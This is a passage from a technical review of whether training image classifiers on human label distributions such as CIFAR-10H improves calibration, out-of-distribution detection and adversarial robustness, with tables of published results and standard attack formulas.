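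The hard-label networks were badly calibrated on ImageNet-Far. Their loss there was 2.9, whereas a perfectly calibrated classifier with ten classes would have an expected loss of at most log 10, or 2.30. The soft-label networks' loss of 1.8 is compatible with good calibration but does not prove it. Peterson and colleagues compared confidence on right and wrong answers only for held-out CIFAR-10H images, so the size of the calibration gain on distant images is unknown.

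### Richer human labels on distant images

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, repeated the test on shifted images with more kinds of labels. They trained five types of network on the CIFAR-10H images in ten folds and tested them on the same sequence of sets, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-Far. Besides hard labels and the CIFAR-10H votes, they used:

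- **Slider ratings**, for which about ten people per image rated how well each of the ten class names matched it
- **Typicality ratings**, for which about 35 people per image rated how typical it was of its class
- **Detailed answers** from CIFAR-10S, with two ways of filling in the 9,000 images it does not cover
- **Label smoothing** at two strengths, about 0.05 to match the votes and 0.2 to match the sliders.

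On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, moderately soft labels gave lower cross-entropy than harder or softer ones. Soft labels had a larger advantage over hard ones on CINIC-10 and ImageNet-Far, as in the 2019 results. The slider labels, the noisiest, also performed better relative to the others on those two datasets.

In a further experiment, Sucholutsky and colleagues varied label softness directly by keeping only the highest k slider ratings for the images without detailed answers. The table shows cross-entropy.

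| Classes kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 v4 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Going from two classes to four raised the loss by 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.10 on ImageNet-Far. Sucholutsky and colleagues take this as a sign that extra softness helps with distant images. It may well help, but general softening would give the same pattern, since lower confidence raises the loss a little on easy images and reduces it a lot on hard ones. Temperature scaling would again be the natural control.

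In their experiments with small training sets, smoothing achieved much of what human votes did. With 80 images per class, cross-entropy was 1.80 for hard labels, 1.71 for the stronger smoothing and 1.67 for CIFAR-10H votes, so smoothing gave about 70% of the votes' improvement. With eight images per class, smoothing did slightly better than the votes, at 2.13 against 2.15. Typicality ratings did worse than hard labels both times, at 2.10 with 80 images and 2.25 with eight. Soft labels evidently do not help just because they come from people. Low typicality is a poor substitute for doubt about the class, because an unusual-looking cat can still clearly be a cat.

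The case for richer labels also has a theoretical side. Sucholutsky and colleagues treat a label as a set of comparisons, such as "this image is closer to cat than to dog", and count how many comparisons n labelled images with k classes provide:

- Hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)
- Soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

With ten classes and one image per class, these formulas give 180 comparisons for hard labels and 900 for soft ones, out of 3,420 possible. With 9,000 images, soft labels give about 5.6 times as many comparisons as hard labels, but both cover only a tiny share of those possible. In theory, therefore, soft labels have the greatest advantage when data are scarce.

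The count assumes that every soft label ranks all the classes without error. Real votes provide much less information. More than a third of CIFAR-10H images have unanimous votes, which don't show whether a cat looks more like a dog or a truck. The theory also doesn't model a change in the images, so it is only indirect evidence that soft labels improve performance under shift.

To check how much the labels reveal about human perception, Sucholutsky and colleagues collected 49,500 similarity judgments. People rated pairs of images from two sets of 100 deliberately ambiguous pictures, on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely similar). Softer human labels generally matched these judgments better, up to a point, while smoothing hard labels brought no improvement. This is good evidence that human soft labels contain information that smoothed labels lack. However, the researchers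 used the judgments to evaluate the labels, so this result does not show that networks use the information to recognise unfamiliar images.

### Corrupted images, new places and new hospitals

CIFAR-10-C would be an obvious next test. It contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. None of the experiments with human label distributions described here used it. Peterson's and Sucholutsky's teams changed the source of the photographs and the breadth of the classes, while Collins's team tested on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

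Training on human votes may make a network's confidence more sensible on damaged images, without necessarily making its answers more accurate. If people disagree more about blurred photographs, the network may learn to be less confident on blurred images. Anyone testing this on CIFAR-10-C would have to keep the originals of the test images out of the training set, because CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10H use the same 10,000 photographs.

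The satellite experiment by Koller and colleagues comes closest to testing soft labels in new places, because its test images came from urban areas outside the training set. The network trained on human label distributions was no more accurate, but its predictions matched the experts' votes better, even after both networks were temperature-scaled, a control missing from the 2019 experiment. That benefit therefore carried over to new cities, although Koller and colleagues fitted the temperatures on images from those cities. Without comparable results from the training cities, we cannot tell whether the benefit was larger or smaller in the new ones.

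There is no comparable result for new hospitals. The Camelyon17 experiments used a single tumour label for each patch, and the bone X-ray study described earlier did not test a change of hospital. Results on Camelyon17 vary widely, so findings from small photographs cannot establish whether soft labels help at new hospitals.

### Recognising images from no known class

A classifier trained on ten classes assigns one of them to every image, even a house number that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such images, usually with a score based on the network's confidence. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

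Human soft labels could help or hurt the detection of unknown objects. They reduce overconfidence, which might keep a network from assigning high confidence to an unknown object such as a house number. But they also train it to assign lower confidence to some familiar animals, which makes those animals harder to distinguish from unknown objects.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested networks trained on CIFAR-10H with two sets of unfamiliar images, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs from other classes). They compared soft labels with label sampling and multipass, the two methods that use one vote at a time. The table gives AUROC for four of their six scores. The energy score is computed from all the logits, and the nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal features.

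| Score | SVHN, soft labels | SVHN, label sampling | SVHN, multipass | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, label sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.863 | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.810 | 0.819 |
| Highest probability | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.803 |
| Entropy | 0.853 | 0.866 | 0.871 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.803 |

Using one vote at a time gave better detection than soft labels on five of the six scores for SVHN, and label sampling beat soft labels on all six for CIFAR-100. The differences are small. On SVHN, the energy score for multipass is only about 1.3 standard errors above that for soft labels, and shuffling the votes differently changed some scores by almost 0.01. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh call the SVHN comparison descriptive because the soft-label results come from ten runs and the others from five.

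The CIFAR-100 comparison between soft labels and label sampling uses matched runs. The smallest p-value is 0.0186, for two of the six scores. A Holm correction for six tests raises it to 0.11, but the correction is strict here because the scores are closely related.

All of these networks learned from the same human votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh report no detection results for majority labels or label smoothing, so their experiment cannot show whether human label distributions help a network recognise unfamiliar images. It does offer weak evidence about how to use the votes.

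## Do human soft labels protect against adversarial examples?

Under adversarial attack, networks trained on human label distributions are less confident in their wrong answers than networks trained on hard labels, but there is little evidence that they give fewer wrong answers. In the 2019 experiment by Peterson and colleagues, a weak attack reduced average accuracy to 21% for hard-label networks and 25% for human-label networks. A stronger attack reduced both to almost zero.

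### How the attacks work

Training changes a classifier's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, by moving every colour value in the image x by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(f, x, y))

Here f is the classifier and y is the correct label. Peterson's team and Collins's team both set ε to 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 128 becomes 124 or 132. People can hardly see such a change, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and the effects add up. If moving any one value by one level changed the gap between two logits by 0.0005, moving them all by four levels would change it by about 6, enough to overturn a two-class prediction made with 99.7% confidence.

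FGSM relies on the loss rising steadily in one direction for the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η · sign(∇_x L(f, x_t, y)))

The step size is η. If a colour value has moved more than ε from the original, Π brings it back to that limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, and some versions restart from several points and keep the best result.

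A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's robustness.

### Attacks on the 2019 networks

Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10H images, using either the original hard labels or human label distributions, and then attacked them. They tried perturbation limits from 4 to 8, found no significant differences between them, and reported the results for 4. The table shows accuracy and cross-entropy after FGSM attacks, averaged over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

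| Network | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, human labels | Change in points | Loss, hard labels | Loss, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | 17% | 29% | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
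| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Accuracy rose for five networks, stayed the same for one and fell for two. The average gain of 3.8 percentage points comes from ResNet, Wide ResNet and ResNet preact, while the other five networks lost 0.2 points on average. Because the results are so uneven, a t-test across the eight networks gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the average gain may be due to chance.

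The loss fell for every network, and its average halved from 5.65 to 2.83. But assigning equal probabilities to all ten classes would give a loss of 2.30, lower than that of six of the eight human-label networks. Lower confidence alone could explain the improvement. If a classifier were as accurate as the hard-label networks but always gave its first choice a probability of 0.21 and split the rest equally, its loss would be about 2.25. Peterson and colleagues did not attack the networks fine-tuned with mixup or class-level labels, so this test cannot separate the effect of the human information in the labels from the effect of softening them.

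PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for every hard-label network and 1% for every human-label network. Peterson and colleagues had expected accuracy to collapse, so they focused on the loss, which rose quickly for the hard-label networks but soon levelled off for the human-label networks. They concluded that networks that behave more like people take much more effort to attack.

However, an attacker usually needs only to change the answer, and PGD did that on almost every image. The loss may level off only because the network's confidence is limited. If a network never gives any class a probability below 0.005, its loss cannot exceed −log(0.005), or about 5.3, even if all its answers are wrong. The number of steps PGD took to change each answer would be a better measure of the effort an attack requires, but Peterson and colleagues do not report it.

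### Losses with random and uniform labels

Collins and colleagues repeated the FGSM test on the networks from their comparison of human, random and uniform labels, in which only 900 training labels varied. The table shows the loss after the attack, with its 95% interval, on held-out images from CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10S.

| Labels for the 900 images | Loss on 3,000 CIFAR-10H images | Loss on 100 CIFAR-10S images |
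|---|---|---|
| Hard | 15.5 ± 7.5 | 15.8 ± 4.7 |
| Random | 13.5 ± 1.4 | 10.7 ± 4.1 |
| Uniform | 10.2 ± 3.8 | 11.8 ± 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 8.8 ± 1.8 | 8.4 ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10S detailed answers | 8.9 ± 1.6 | 9.1 ± 1.6 |

The human votes from CIFAR-10H gave the lowest loss on both sets. Their advantage over hard labels is 1.7 standard errors on the larger set and 2.9 on the smaller one, assuming independent runs, so it is probably real. Their advantage over uniform labels is only 0.7 and 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. On the larger set, uniform labels gave 78% as much improvement as the human votes.

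The exact probabilities in the human labels also seem to matter little here. When Collins and colleagues simulated people who named two classes without saying which was more likely, the loss was 8.6, compared with 8.4 for the full answers.

Collins and colleagues do not report accuracy after the attack, and all of these losses are very high. A loss of 8.75 means the typical probability on the label was about 1 in 6,300, so the attack must have been very effective on the human-label networks too. They also tried PGD but left it out because the results were unstable.

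*Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) used the same FGSM test on networks trained with blended images. People judged the proportions of the two original pictures in 2,070 blends, and the researchers trained networks on the averaged judgments. Even on this weak test, these networks performed worse than ones trained on the labels mixup generates automatically, so human labels are not always better than automatic ones.

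### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Some defences rely on gradient masking, which makes attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. The gradient disappears or points in an unhelpful direction, so an attack that follows it doesn't find the small changes that would still fool the classifier. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) describes this as destroying the gradients that attacks need instead of reducing the model's error.

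A classifier with two classes shows how a gradient can disappear. Let m be the gap between the correct logit and the other one. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and its gradient with respect to the image is:

∇_x L = −(1 − q) · ∇_x m

Here q is the probability of the correct class, and 1 − q is roughly exp(−m) when the gap m is large. At a gap of 5, 1 − q is about 0.007, which is still large enough for FGSM to work because it uses only the sign of the gradient. At a gap of 110, 1 − q is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

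Defensive distillation produces large logit gaps. It trains one network at a high softmax temperature, then uses that network's predictions as soft labels to train a second network at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1. If the training temperature was 100, the second network has learned a logit gap of 500 where a network trained at a temperature of 1 would have learned a gap of 5.

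Peterson and colleagues expected human labels to help partly because earlier work had found that knowledge distillation could make models more robust to adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on one dataset and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another, and made gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller.

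The protection from defensive distillation failed against attacks designed to defeat it. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits before the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST images as the wrong digit they had chosen. They also found, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), that three newer attacks succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

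Training on human label distributions does not inflate the logits in this way, because softer labels keep the gaps between them small. Label smoothing is a closer comparison. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that it generally improved robustness against several attacks, including FGSM.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested that kind of claim with stronger attacks. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing of ε = 0.9, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. They compared it with a network trained adversarially, meaning that it learned to correctly classify adversarial examples created during training. The table shows accuracy at an attack limit of 8.

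| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD with 18 restarts and varied target classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD with 20 deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| PGD images made to fool an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

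Label smoothing gives higher accuracy than adversarial training against FGSM and ordinary PGD, but attacks with better starting points reduce its accuracy to almost zero. Adversarial training loses only a few percentage points against the same attacks. The last row shows that the ordinary attacks had missed existing adversarial examples, since images made to fool a different network also fooled the smoothed one. PGD was also less effective with 20 steps than with 10, which suggests that it was getting stuck. Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing does not bring real robustness.

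Human labels are, on average, about as soft as labels smoothed with ε = 0.05, but Fu and colleagues found that smoothing had a marked effect against PGD only when ε was above 0.3. This agrees with the 2019 experiment, in which PGD reduced accuracy to 1% and almost eliminated the small advantage that the human-label networks had under FGSM. The smoothing results show why success against FGSM is poor evidence of protection, though they do not prove that gradient masking caused that advantage.

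### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, and a third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) reports that label smoothing improved results under AutoAttack by only 2.12% on CIFAR-10 and 1.11% on CIFAR-100.

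RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, tests CIFAR-10 models using AutoAttack with a limit of 8. An ordinarily trained Wide ResNet in the ranking has 94.78% accuracy on normal images and 0.00% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 robust models in this part of the ranking and found an average accuracy under attack of 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%. The human-label networks had 1% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 4, half the limit used in RobustBench.

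Adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal images. The adversarially trained models Bunzel analysed averaged 87.5%, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Peterson and colleagues found no such loss from fine-tuning on human labels. That matters to someone who wants better probabilities on normal images, but it does not make human labels an alternative defence against adversarial examples.

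Nobody seems to have tested human label distributions under AutoAttack or combined them with adversarial training. The recent CIFAR-10H experiments by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh do not include an adversarial attack. The closest test uses soft labels that a network refines during its own training. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that this method is especially effective against AutoAttack, and also tests it on data with 40% of the labels corrupted. Soft labels may therefore be useful in adversarial training, but this evidence does not involve human votes.

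Such a combination would still need careful testing. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) built a version of adversarial training in which heavy label smoothing masked the gradients, making the network look more robust to PGD than it was. One safeguard is to test a defence with an attack designed specifically for it. *MeanSparse* (2024) did this for its own technique, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features and is the method behind the best model in Bunzel's analysis. The tailored attack was stronger than 50 steps of ordinary PGD, but the technique still gave a significant improvement.

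### Using human votes to estimate how robust a classifier could be

Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible, because even a small change can make some images ambiguous to people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and showed people the attacked images that the network got wrong. The people also failed to classify many of these images.

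Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H to estimate this limit. They did not train on the votes. Instead, they used them to measure the label uncertainty of each image:

u(x) = 1 − η_c + max_{y≠c} η_y

Here c is the dataset's label and η_y is the share of people who chose class y. The score is 0 when everyone chooses the dataset's label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different class. If 60% of people choose cat for a photograph, 30% choose dog and 10% choose deer, the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the dataset's label is "cat", and 1 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.3 if it is "dog".

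More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. Zhang and Evans also mention some 400 apparently mislabelled images with scores above 1.2. This cannot be right, because 400 images would be 4% of the dataset, about twice the share that scores above 0.7. A score above 1 also means that another class received more votes than the original label, and other work on CIFAR-10H found this on only about 0.8% of images.

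To get from these scores to a limit, suppose that a classifier is wrong on a set of images E. An attacker can succeed on any image within distance ε of E, because a small change moves it into that set. The share of vulnerable images is therefore the size of the enlarged set E_ε. The most robust classifier possible is the one whose errors form the set with the smallest enlargement:

highest possible robustness = 1 − min μ(E_ε), where μ(E) ≥ α and the average of u over E is at least γ

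The function μ gives the share of all images in a set, and α is the classifier's error rate on normal images. Earlier estimates left out the condition on u, so the best set of errors could consist of the clearest images, far from any other class. No sensible training method would produce a classifier that fails only on those images, and real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous ones. Zhang and Evans found that the errors of robust models had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all images, so they set γ to 0.17.

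For classifiers with at least 8% error on normal images, they estimated that accuracy under attacks with a limit of 8 could reach at most about 82%. The estimate without human labels was 90%, and the best model at the time reached 66%. The model in Bunzel's analysis, at 75.28%, is much closer to the estimated maximum, but it has only 6.4% error on normal images, so its own limit should be somewhat higher than 82%.

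The 82% limit is an estimate. Zhang and Evans looked for the best set of errors with a step-by-step search on half of the 10,000 images, and such a search can miss better sets that would raise the limit. The condition on u describes the mistakes of existing classifiers, and a new training method might produce different ones.

Zhang and Evans also tested whether a classifier does better if it declines to classify images with high label uncertainty. Leaving out the most uncertain 2% raised one adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% that would result if the network had failed on every image left out. In practice, new images don't come with 50 human votes each. A network trained on human label distributions could predict the uncertainty instead, but an attacker could try to manipulate that prediction too.
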